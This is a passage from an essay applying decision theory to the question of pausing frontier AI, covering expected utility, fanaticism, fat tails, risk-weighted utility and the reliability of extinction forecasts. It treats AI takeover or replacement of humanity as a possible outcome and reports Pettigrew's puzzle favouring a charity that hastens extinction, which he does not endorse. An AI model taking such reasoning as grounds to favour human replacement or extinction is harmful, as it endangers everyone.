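There is also an argument against drawing such a sharp line. Imagine a long series of outcomes running from a flourishing world down to extinction, each only slightly worse than the one before. Most people would accept some gamble between neighbouring outcomes. They would probably also agree that if the bad outcome of a gamble becomes slightly worse, better odds can make up for it. Anyone who accepts this at every step ends up accepting a gamble whose bad outcome is extinction, which they meant to refuse. To avoid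 this, they must name a step at which better odds can no longer make up for the worse outcome.

Extinction is a more natural place for that step than most outcomes, because humanity could recover from a disaster that left a few thousand survivors but not from one that left none. Yet those few thousand might also fail to recover, so near-extinction carries a risk of extinction, as does any large war or epidemic to a much smaller degree. Someone who gave absolute priority to avoiding extinction would therefore have to judge air travel almost entirely by how much worse it could make the worst imaginable pandemic.

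### Astronomical but finite

Extinction can be far worse than eight billion deaths without being infinitely bad. On the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, the loss includes the lives of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he estimated that humanity could include more than 10^23 people if it spread across the nearby galaxies.

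The essay compares the cost of delay with the cost of risk. If the future lasts T years and each year is about equally valuable, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by r gains a fraction r of it. The two balance when

D = r × T.

If T is one billion years and r is one percentage point, D is 10 million years. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that a one-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

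The person-affecting view gives a very different exchange rate between risk and delay. With the 1,400 extra years of life in Bostrom's 2026 model, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth 14 years per person. About 0.76% of the population dies during a year's delay. If each of them would otherwise have had the 1,400 years, the average loss across the whole population is nearly 11 years per person. The one-point reduction is therefore worth about 16 months of delay. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the exclusive concern with people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Bostrom originally planned to include an impersonal analysis too, but left it for future work that he says may never get done.

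Supporters of a pause have used astronomical values in explicit expected-value calculations. One calculation values superintelligence that goes well at 10^26 dollars, superintelligence that goes wrong at −10^18 dollars (a trillion future lives at a million dollars each), and never building it at zero. It assumes that building superintelligence by 2034 has a 50% chance of going well, and that waiting until 2100 raises the chance to 70% but reduces the value of success by 1%. Building early is then worth about 5 × 10^25 dollars and waiting about 6.9 × 10^25. Waiting would still be better if 66 years of research raised the chance of success from 50% to only 51%.

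The harm done by the catastrophe has almost no effect on this result, since it is a hundred-millionth of the prize. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of getting the prize, which a permanent ban reduces to zero. By the same figures, building superintelligence at once is better than never building it as long as the chance of success is greater than about one in 100 million. In the small decision table, h is almost zero for a ban that nobody ever lifts, so the break-even probability is almost 100%. Astronomical stakes are therefore a strong argument for a pause that reduces the risk even slightly, but an equally strong argument against a permanent ban. Such a ban might itself count as an existential catastrophe, since some philosophers define the term to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

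The stakes are astronomical only if humanity, once past the danger from AI, would be safe for a very long time. Suppose instead that every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v and so on, which adds up to 4v. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the total to 5v. The gain of v is the same at any constant risk, because removing a higher risk does more to improve this century's odds but leaves less future to save. In this model, one percentage point of risk is worth five years of delay, not 10 million. Anyone who believes the stakes are astronomical must therefore expect the risk to fall close to zero later on. One reason to expect this is that a well-behaved superintelligence might protect humanity, but someone who relies on that has another reason to oppose a permanent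 ban.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, raises a further objection about what would come after humanity. (This is Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, not the MIRI researcher of the same surname.) If an asteroid killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle the galaxies, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might build its own civilisation. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, a disaster for the eight billion people alive but not the loss of 10^23 future lives. A utilitarian who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future must therefore hold that the AI civilisation would be worth less than the human one, perhaps because its members would not be conscious. They must also show that a delay would permanently improve the future instead of postponing a takeover that happens anyway.

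Barnett prefers to compare effects on people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgements fit the rate of about 16 months per point. (He says that nearly a billion people would die during the ten years. At today's death rate it would be about 620 million.)

The premise about the worth of AI successors need not be as strong as it first appears. Let w be the value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of a human-led one. Replacement then loses a fraction 1 − w of the future's value. Even if w is 0.99, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point is still worth 100,000 years of delay. One could reply that nobody knows w, and that it may just as well be above 1. If its expected value were 1.01, the same arithmetic would favour hastening a takeover. Nobody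 can estimate the worth of minds that do not yet exist to within 1%, so I think this is a reason to distrust such astronomical sums, whether they favour delay or haste.

The premise about permanence is harder to satisfy. A pause would meet it if researchers learned to align superintelligence in that time, but not if the pause ended first.

### Tiny chances of vast stakes

If the future may hold 10^23 lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion saves 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks any chance, however small, of a large enough benefit above any guaranteed benefit. Expected utility theory is fanatical when utilities have no upper limit.

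Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, shows why this is troubling. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. If you think the threat has a one in a quadrillion (10^15) chance of being real and the stranger mentions 10^18 people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is a thousand, so you should apparently pay. If you lower your estimate of the probability, the stranger can always name a number large enough to offset the change.

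An argument for a moratorium would be open to the same complaint if it multiplied a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster by 10^23 lives. The same calculation could also easily be used to argue against a moratorium, because there is surely at least a one-in-a-trillion chance that one would cause extinction, for instance by depriving people of a technology they turned out to need.

One repair is to put limits on utility. If no outcome is better than 1 or worse than 0, a one-in-a-trillion chance can never be worth more than a trillionth, so the mugger cannot make up for a tiny probability by threatening something worse. This requires no change to the axioms. But once the numbers are large enough, each additional life has to count for less than the one before. Smith makes a similar objection to schemes in which each further sufferer adds less to the badness of an outcome, because they value different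 people's wellbeing differently.

Another repair is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Smith, following the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, uses this to avoid an absurd consequence of lexical priority. If saving a life always comes before relieving headaches, nobody may drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because the drive might kill someone. With a threshold, the driver may ignore that risk if it is small enough. However, the rule's results depend on what counts as one outcome. Smith imagines a huge pile of identical-looking pills, all painkillers except for one poisoned pill. Handing over the poisoned pill is extremely improbable, but so is handing over any other particular pill, so if each pill counts as a separate outcome, the rule would require ignoring every possible outcome.

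Small risks also add up. If each of a thousand training runs has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction, a developer who ignores any risk below a threshold of one in 50,000 would ignore the risk from every run, even though the total risk is about 1%.

These puzzles matter less to the debate about frontier AI than the frequent mentions of Pascal suggest, because the estimates in dispute are mostly between 1% and 50%. A 1% chance that everyone dies means an expected 82 million deaths among people already alive, which is serious even to someone who gives future generations no weight. A probability threshold high enough to exclude a 1% risk would also exclude most of the fire risks that people insure against.

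The probability that a particular decision makes the difference can be much smaller. A coalition led by the United States and China might lower the risk by several percentage points, whereas one person who signs a petition might lower it by one part in a billion. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still save eight lives in expectation, which is worth the effort of signing. The argument becomes Pascalian only when the chance of making a difference is so small that the effort is worthwhile only if the person also counts the inhabitants of distant galaxies.

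### Too little weight on rare disasters

Some critics have the opposite worry, that expected utility theory neglects improbable catastrophes. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky offers a proof of this in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000). She calls a ranking insensitive to small-probability events if, for any two options it ranks, there is some probability ε such that changing the outcomes in states with a total probability below ε never reverses the ranking, however extreme the change.

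When utilities are bounded, changing the outcomes in sufficiently improbable states cannot reverse a strict expected-utility ranking of two options. If all utilities lie between −K and K, changing an outcome moves its utility by at most 2K. Changing the outcomes of both options in states with total probability ε therefore moves the difference between their expected utilities by at most 4Kε. If the original difference is Δ, the ranking stays the same whenever ε is below Δ/(4K).

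The mathematics is correct, but it is much less damaging than it sounds. The "insensitivity" means only that there is a break-even probability, which in the small decision table is 10% when h is 0.9 and one in 10,000 when h is 0.9999. Because ε depends on the options being compared, no fixed probability exists below which extinction always stops affecting the choice.

Chichilnisky also mentions a calculation in which losing all irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would reduce GDP by at most 2.5%. This is a good reason not to measure utility by GDP, but standard decision theory does not require doing so.

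In a later paper, Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, sets out three axioms of her own. A ranking must be linear and continuous in the utilities of the outcomes, and it must be sensitive both to rare events and to frequent ones. She proves that any such ranking has the form

W(x) = λ × EU(x) + (1 − λ) × R(x),

where λ is strictly between 0 and 1, EU is an expected utility and R puts all its weight on rare events. In one of her examples, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and R is the level that the utilities approach as the numbers grow. What happens in state 1, or in the first million states, makes no difference to R.

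This requires an infinite series of states with ever smaller probabilities. R has no effect in a table with two states, one of them a catastrophe with a probability of 5%, and Chichilnisky shows that without rare events her axioms are consistent with expected utility theory. The formal theory therefore changes very little for somebody who puts the risk from AI at 1% or more. She also suggests rules of thumb, such as maximising the expected supply of electricity while minimising the chance of a blackout. A government could adopt a similar rule for AI, but it could not use her theorem to work out how much benefit to give up for a given reduction in risk.

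Chichilnisky's discussion of an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow is more helpful. Arrow's version of continuity implies that receiving one cent with a small enough chance of death is better than receiving nothing, and he admitted that this may sound outrageous. Chichilnisky would let a person refuse the cent however small the chance of death, yet accept a small risk of death for a billion dollars or for a drug that cures an otherwise incurable cancer. The promised benefits of frontier AI look more like the drug than the cent, so someone who agrees with her about Arrow's example could still favour continuing the research.

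She thinks the refusal is a rational response to fear, and cites brain scans in which extreme fear activates regions such as the amygdala during decisions. *The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2009) reports experiments that added a catastrophic outcome to a lottery. Fear led some subjects to concentrate on the catastrophe in a way that expected utility theory cannot explain. This is evidence about how people choose, and it does not follow that a government should choose the same way. Chanel and Chichilnisky also describe these subjects as focusing "excessively" on catastrophe, which seems inconsistent with calling their response rational.

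The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more drastic result, his "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). When people do not know how a system works, their probabilities for extreme outcomes fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse, even after they have learnt what they can from the data. Statisticians call such distributions fat-tailed. Suppose each step towards greater damage is half as likely as the previous one but four times as bad. Each step then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite. If each step were only an eighth as likely as the previous one, the additions would halve each time and the total would be finite.

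An infinite expected loss would help supporters of a halt no more than an infinitely bad extinction would. Unless the halt made the expected loss finite, halting and continuing research would tie, because both would have an infinite expected loss.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, William Nordhaus (2009) agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. In particular, it requires that losses have no limit. Extinction normally sets a limit, because the death toll cannot rise once everybody is dead. (For someone who fears that AI could cause unlimited suffering, worse than extinction, losses have no such limit.) The evidence is mixed even for climate change. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested the theorem in three models and found support for it in only one, at low discount rates, though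 their meta-analysis could not rule it out.

### Choices that change the chooser

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, raises a different difficulty about utilities. People cannot know what some experiences will be like for them until they have them, and those experiences also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Expected utility theory starts from one utility function, so it cannot settle whether the values people hold before or after the experience should count.

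The best outcome in the table, a world in which superintelligence has gone well, is hard to give a utility because living in it could change what people value. Extinction does not raise this difficulty, because it leaves nobody with new values. Somebody who gives the best outcome a utility of 1 has not lived the life they are judging, which may involve no paid work, centuries of health and constant dealings with minds much cleverer than their own. A long halt could also change people's values, if they grew up with permanent controls on computing and came to regard them as normal.

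Paul's argument applies only partly to societies. It is mainly about people who choose by imagining what their own lives would be like, whereas a government can also compare health, income or freedom without imagining anyone's experience. Societies also often make choices that change their members' values, for instance by introducing compulsory schooling. Barnett sees no reason to think that Britain should have industrialised more cautiously. But people today make that judgement with values formed in an industrial society, and a hand-loom weaver of 1820 might have disagreed.

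Superintelligence poses a further problem because nobody has been through it, whereas a prospective parent can at least ask other parents. Later approval would also be poor evidence that the choice had been right, because the systems might have shaped what people wanted.

A decider can use present values and accept that they give only a rough utility for success. Suppose catastrophe has utility 0, the halted world 0.5, and success anything from 0.6 to 1. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then between 17% and 50%. If the risk is 10%, the decider should proceed whichever utility in that range is right. If it is 30%, the calculation gives no answer until they decide whose values to use.

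## Risk aversion beyond utility

Suppose two people agree on the utility of every outcome and on the probability that frontier AI ends in catastrophe. According to expected utility theory, they cannot both be rational if one strictly prefers a halt and the other strictly prefers to proceed. Some philosophers disagree. They think a rational person may also care about how an option's value is spread over its possible outcomes, and may refuse a gamble with higher expected utility because it could end badly.

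Expected utility theory attributes all risk aversion to the curvature of the utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates what this leaves out with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first cup but hates the thought of having none. The theory has to describe both as getting less from a second cup than from the first, which is true of only one of them.

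In a related result, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. A utility function curved enough to explain ordinary caution about small bets therefore implies absurd caution about larger ones.

### The Allais choices

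In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no utility function can explain. In a common version, somebody chooses an option and then draws one of 100 tickets, whose prizes depend on that option.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice 1, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Choice 2, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
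| Choice 2, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people play safe in choice 1 and take the risk in choice 2. Let $0 have a utility of 0. Playing safe in choice 1 then implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and taking the risk in choice 2 implies the opposite. Within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same under both options. The two choices differ only in the amount those tickets pay, so most people's preferences violate independence.

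A moratorium could produce the same pattern. Suppose further research has a 10% chance of greatly improving life, a 1% chance of killing everyone, and an 89% chance of making no difference. If humanity is otherwise safe, a halt guarantees that people keep what they have, and a cautious government might choose it. Now suppose that in the 89% of cases where AI makes no difference, a plague kills everyone. A halt then offers only an 11% chance of survival, and the same government might well prefer research, which offers a 10% chance of something much better. Independence forbids choosing the halt in the first case and research in the second.

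The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: give up expected utility theory, call the usual preferences irrational, or describe the outcomes in more detail. Savage gave the second response. He had chosen as most people do, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake.

People who prefer the finer description point out that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. If "$0 and regret" is a different outcome from "$0", the contradiction disappears. This is hard to apply to extinction, which leaves nobody to feel regret, although one could still hold that an avoidable extinction is worse than an unavoidable one. But with enough such redescriptions, any preferences satisfy the axioms, and the theory rules nothing out.

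### Weighting the worse outcomes

Buchak gives up expected utility theory. Her replacement, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities, a risk function r. Put an option's outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The option is worth

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The agent starts from the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases, and it gives 0 for impossibility and 1 for certainty. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it.

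Setting r(p) = p² reproduces the Allais pattern. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. In choice 1, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or about 0.990. In choice 2, the safe option is worth 0.11², or about 0.012, and the risky one is worth 0.1² × 2, or 0.020.

Buchak's theory lowers the threshold in Bostrom's simplest comparison, between 40 more years of life and a chance of 1,400. If x is the risk of death, launching superintelligence is better when

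(1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 83%, instead of 97%. (Strictly, the 40 and the 1,400 are averages, and a cautious person dislikes the spread around them too. With constant death rates and this risk function, that halves the value of both, so the threshold stays the same.) If extra years also lose value at the rate Bostrom took from health economics, the threshold falls to 73%.

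| Model | Break-even, expected utility | With r(p) = p^1.5 | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 97% | 91% | 83% |
| Bostrom, with 3% discounting | 44% | 32% | 25% |
| Jones, coefficient of 2 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

So the rival theory changes how much risk is acceptable but doesn't rule out the gamble. When the halted world is nearly as good as success, squaring the probability roughly halves the acceptable risk. Raising Jones's coefficient from 1 to 2 has a larger effect.

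If the utility of 0.9 comes from the decider's indifference between the halted world and a 90% chance of success, it already includes their dislike of risk, so applying r as well would count that dislike twice. With r(p) = p², the same indifference gives the halted world a utility of 0.81, and the break-even probability is still 10%. The theory changes the result only when the utilities come from another source, such as a count of years lived.

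It does fit one common judgement better than Jones's models do, namely that a 10% chance of everybody dying is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. If utility is the number of survivors and r(p) = p², the 10% chance is as bad as the certain death of 19% of the population.

### Objections to the theory

Defenders of independence think the 89 tickets obviously should not matter, since they pay the same whichever option a person chooses. Buchak's supporters can answer that those tickets determine whether $0 is a rare misfortune or the usual result, and that a person may reasonably care which it is.

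The most widely discussed objection concerns choices over time. Suppose the otherwise safe government from the earlier example assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to extinction, the present world and successful AI, and let r(p) = p². The government prefers halting (1) to proceeding (0.990). It then learns that AI will make a difference. The chance of success is now 10 in 11, proceeding is worth about 1.65, and the government wants to proceed. The only other thing it could have learned is that AI would make no difference, in which case proceeding would have done no harm. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would have wanted to proceed both before and after the news. The cautious government can stick to halting only by binding itself in advance, for instance with a ban that is hard to repeal, or by refusing to learn whether AI will make a difference.

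Caution can also guarantee a worse outcome. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally and thinks the migration is as likely to have started as not. On Monday she can visit a reserve with 49 new species, or one with 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has. On Tuesday she can see another 49, or 100 if the migration has started and none if it has not. If she chooses cautiously on both days, she sees 98 species, but taking both gambles would have given her 100 whether or not the migration had started.

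Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows both choices are coming, she can plan ahead and take both gambles. If she doesn't know, her loss proves little, because an expected utility maximiser whose evidence changes between two bets can also end up with a pair that is bound to lose. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to a similar charge about Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Pettigrew's reply is fair, but it means that how much risk to accept in one choice depends on which other choices are coming. This dependence matters less for extinction than for birdwatching, since no other gamble benefits humanity in exactly the cases where AI has killed everyone.

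### Whose attitude to risk

Even if a person may be as cautious as they like with their own life, a government deciding on a moratorium chooses for billions of people with different attitudes to risk. Buchak proposes that someone choosing for one other person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for an acquaintance, where the fact that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. If most people would take a particular risk but a sizeable minority would not, the majority's preference is not a good enough reason to take it on the acquaintance's behalf.

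In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) tries to extend the rule to groups. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, and the leader must decide at once whether to go on. If she falls, they all fall. Everyone values the summit equally and fears injury equally, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and concludes that whoever chooses for a group that might be harmed should give the cautious members extra weight. But he does not give them a veto. He says a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to oppose them.

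One way to combine people's attitudes to risk is to take a weighted average of their risk functions. Suppose half the population has r(p) = p and the other half, which is more cautious, has r(p) = p² and gets three times the weight. If a halted world is worth 0.9, the break-even probability is 5.9%. It would be 10% if everyone were neutral about risk and 5.1% if everyone were cautious.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that the example of the climbers supports any such rule. They think a more natural explanation is that the leader should not expose the others to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

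They also question why other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. If a person's attitude to risk is only a view about how to pursue their own goals, others have little reason to adopt it. If it is part of what is good for that person, a puzzle arises when a policy-maker must choose between two policies for Ann and Bob, who both have Allais preferences.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
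|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: Ann gets | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| Policy A: Bob gets | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Policy B: Ann gets | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
| Policy B: Bob gets | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann prefers policy A because it gives her a certain benefit. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. In every column, the two policies provide the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial policy-maker should therefore be indifferent between them, even though both people affected prefer A. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk are probably not part of anyone's interests. They mention, but do not claim to refute, the reply that impartiality is about people's prospects as well as final results.

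The rule is even harder to apply to future people, because the choice affects who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties or a different child in her thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be certain to have a satisfactory life, and would grow up loving risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other.

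An obvious repair, judging each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist under it, has implausible consequences. A couple deciding where to raise a child should choose a slightly worse home in the city over a better one in the suburbs if city life would teach the child to like gambling. Similarly, a government could make a dangerous AI policy more acceptable by raising a generation to like gambling. Pettigrew instead suggests choosing cautiously if every population that might exist would be cautious overall, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition is likely to hold. The difficulty mostly disappears on the person-affecting view, because the people it counts already exist.

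### When survival is the risky option

So far, extinction has been the worst outcome, and extra caution has favoured a halt. Pettigrew points out that humanity could also survive and be miserable for a very long time. He sets out four futures, with utility measured in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives each future's weight when r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with that risk function would accept about 35 new species for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or none.

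| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion very happy people for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 10 billion miserable people for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 or to one that raises it by the same amount, with the other probabilities adjusting in proportion. Under expected utility theory, the long happy future counts 100 times as much as the long miserable one, and preventing extinction is worth about a billion happy years. Under the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p^1.5, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so a risk-averse donor should give to the charity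 that hastens extinction. If anyone choosing for others must be risk-averse, then donors who are not risk-averse themselves should give to that charity too.

Pettigrew offers this as a difficulty for longtermists and does not recommend acting on it. He had already said in a 2021 Cardiff University post, *Choosing a future for humanity*, that he did not accept the conclusion and that the task was to find the mistake. In the same post, he names advanced AI among the technologies that could lead to any of these futures.

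He found the result robust to changes in the probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to other assumptions. With the same risk function, it reverses if the long happy future is worth more than about two and a half times what he assumed. It also reverses if the probability of the long miserable future is one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. With a more cautious risk function, such as r(p) = p², the result holds under larger changes in the value of the happy future.

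Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that extinction is a poor way to prevent misery, even for a very cautious person. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with an equal chance of a good future than with an equal chance of extinction. Working against permanent totalitarianism would make a good future more likely in this way. The realistic ways of hastening extinction would also tend to make misery more likely. One of their examples is rushing towards advanced AI, which might take power from humanity without causing its extinction.

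They also give a case in which caution counts against waiting. Two planets each have a utility of 100 if their civilisation becomes a utopia, −100 if it becomes a dystopia and 0 if it is extinct. There is a 70% chance that both would become utopias and a 30% chance that both would become dystopias. With r(p) = p², people on one planet reject this gamble and intend to end their own civilisation. If they wait, they have a 50% chance of gaining the technology to end the other one too. Waiting only adds an ability they would want to use, yet it is worth −15.5, while ending their own civilisation at once is worth −2. This is because waiting adds a middle outcome, in which both civilisations are extinct, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. A risk-weighted calculation may therefore not favour a pause, even if people might gain abilities during it that they would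 want to use.

Buchak draws a different lesson from her theory. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that people who must choose between reducing extinction risk and improving the health of those alive today are morally required to reduce the risk.

Whether greater risk aversion favours a moratorium depends on which outcomes count as worst and which option makes them more likely. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, successful AI 1, and lasting misery −10, and let the risk function be r(p) = p². If building AI brings a 5% chance of misery and otherwise succeeds, its expected utility is 0.45, so an expected utility maximiser should prefer it to a halt that is certain to yield 0.4. Its risk-weighted value is about −0.07, so a decider with this risk function should prefer the halt.

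Risk aversion can favour proceeding if the misery could result from halting instead. Suppose that the lasting authoritarian rule Barnett and Scher worry about in a halted world has a 5% chance of happening and would be as bad as the misery in the last example, and that the halted world is otherwise worth 0.9. Halting then has an expected utility of 0.355, so an expected utility maximiser should choose it over an AI with a 70% chance of killing everyone and a 30% chance of success. But halting's risk-weighted value is about −0.16, against 0.09 for the AI, so the cautious decider should proceed.

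## Whether the probability of catastrophe is usable

Every calculation so far has taken p, the probability that frontier AI ends in catastrophe, as given. A government can use a break-even probability only if it has an estimate of p to compare it with. Published estimates run from nearly zero to more than one half, and some people think nobody knows the value.

### What the estimates measure

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause now. He says he does not claim precision. The number reflects several basic disputes that he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course. A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,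 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). He rated the risk from existing models as low.

Larger groups give lower estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), reports the results of a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in forecasting) spent months trying to persuade one another. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) cites the largest survey of AI researchers, whose answers varied with the wording of the question.

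| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | October 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone (no end date) | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as extinction | 38% to 51% of them said at least 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
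| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter said 1% or more |

Some of the disagreement is about which time period and outcomes the probability covers. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% risk per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, so Hubinger may be no more optimistic than Irving. "As bad as extinction" also includes outcomes other than extinction.

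The decision table should use the probability of catastrophe if people proceed, which none of these figures quite measures. A forecast of what will happen also allows for the chance that governments halt research or that nobody manages to build superintelligence. Someone who sees a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is built, would forecast only 3%. A reader's comment under Kapoor and Narayanan's essay makes a similar point about asteroids. If people were sure to deflect any asteroid, the forecast risk would be zero, but they would still need to deflect them.

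Some experts do state the conditions on which their forecasts depend. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* reports that David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped to set up the UK institute, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. In a lecture that Henry attended, Christiano declined to give a number and said that whether the risk was 5%, 50% or 90%, it was plausible enough to prepare for. Preparation may well be worthwhile at all three probabilities, but a halt may not be.

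### The case against using the numbers

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should ignore all such figures. They argue from the liberal principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who restricts AI because of a 10% risk must therefore be able to justify the 10%. Kapoor and Narayanan know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that each fails here.

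Insurers price a driver's policy by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that no reference class is uniquely correct, even for cars. But the classes people have proposed for AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and these provide no evidence about whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

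A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, adds that these data eventually outweigh people's initial beliefs. No comparable theory connects the observed behaviour of today's AI systems to the probability of extinction.

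The remaining possibility is to trust forecasters who have good track records. Kapoor and Narayanan object that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting superintelligence, and that a track record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same except that G states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Kapoor and Narayanan calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably that F is better.

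That number is misleadingly high, because F and G answer different questions and only one question in a hundred concerns an event that rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough. The difference between a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk also matters only to some decision-makers. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, the break-even probability is 4.9%, so proceeding is the better choice at either risk. The worry about whether skill carries over is much harder to answer.

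Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote they acknowledge reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom.

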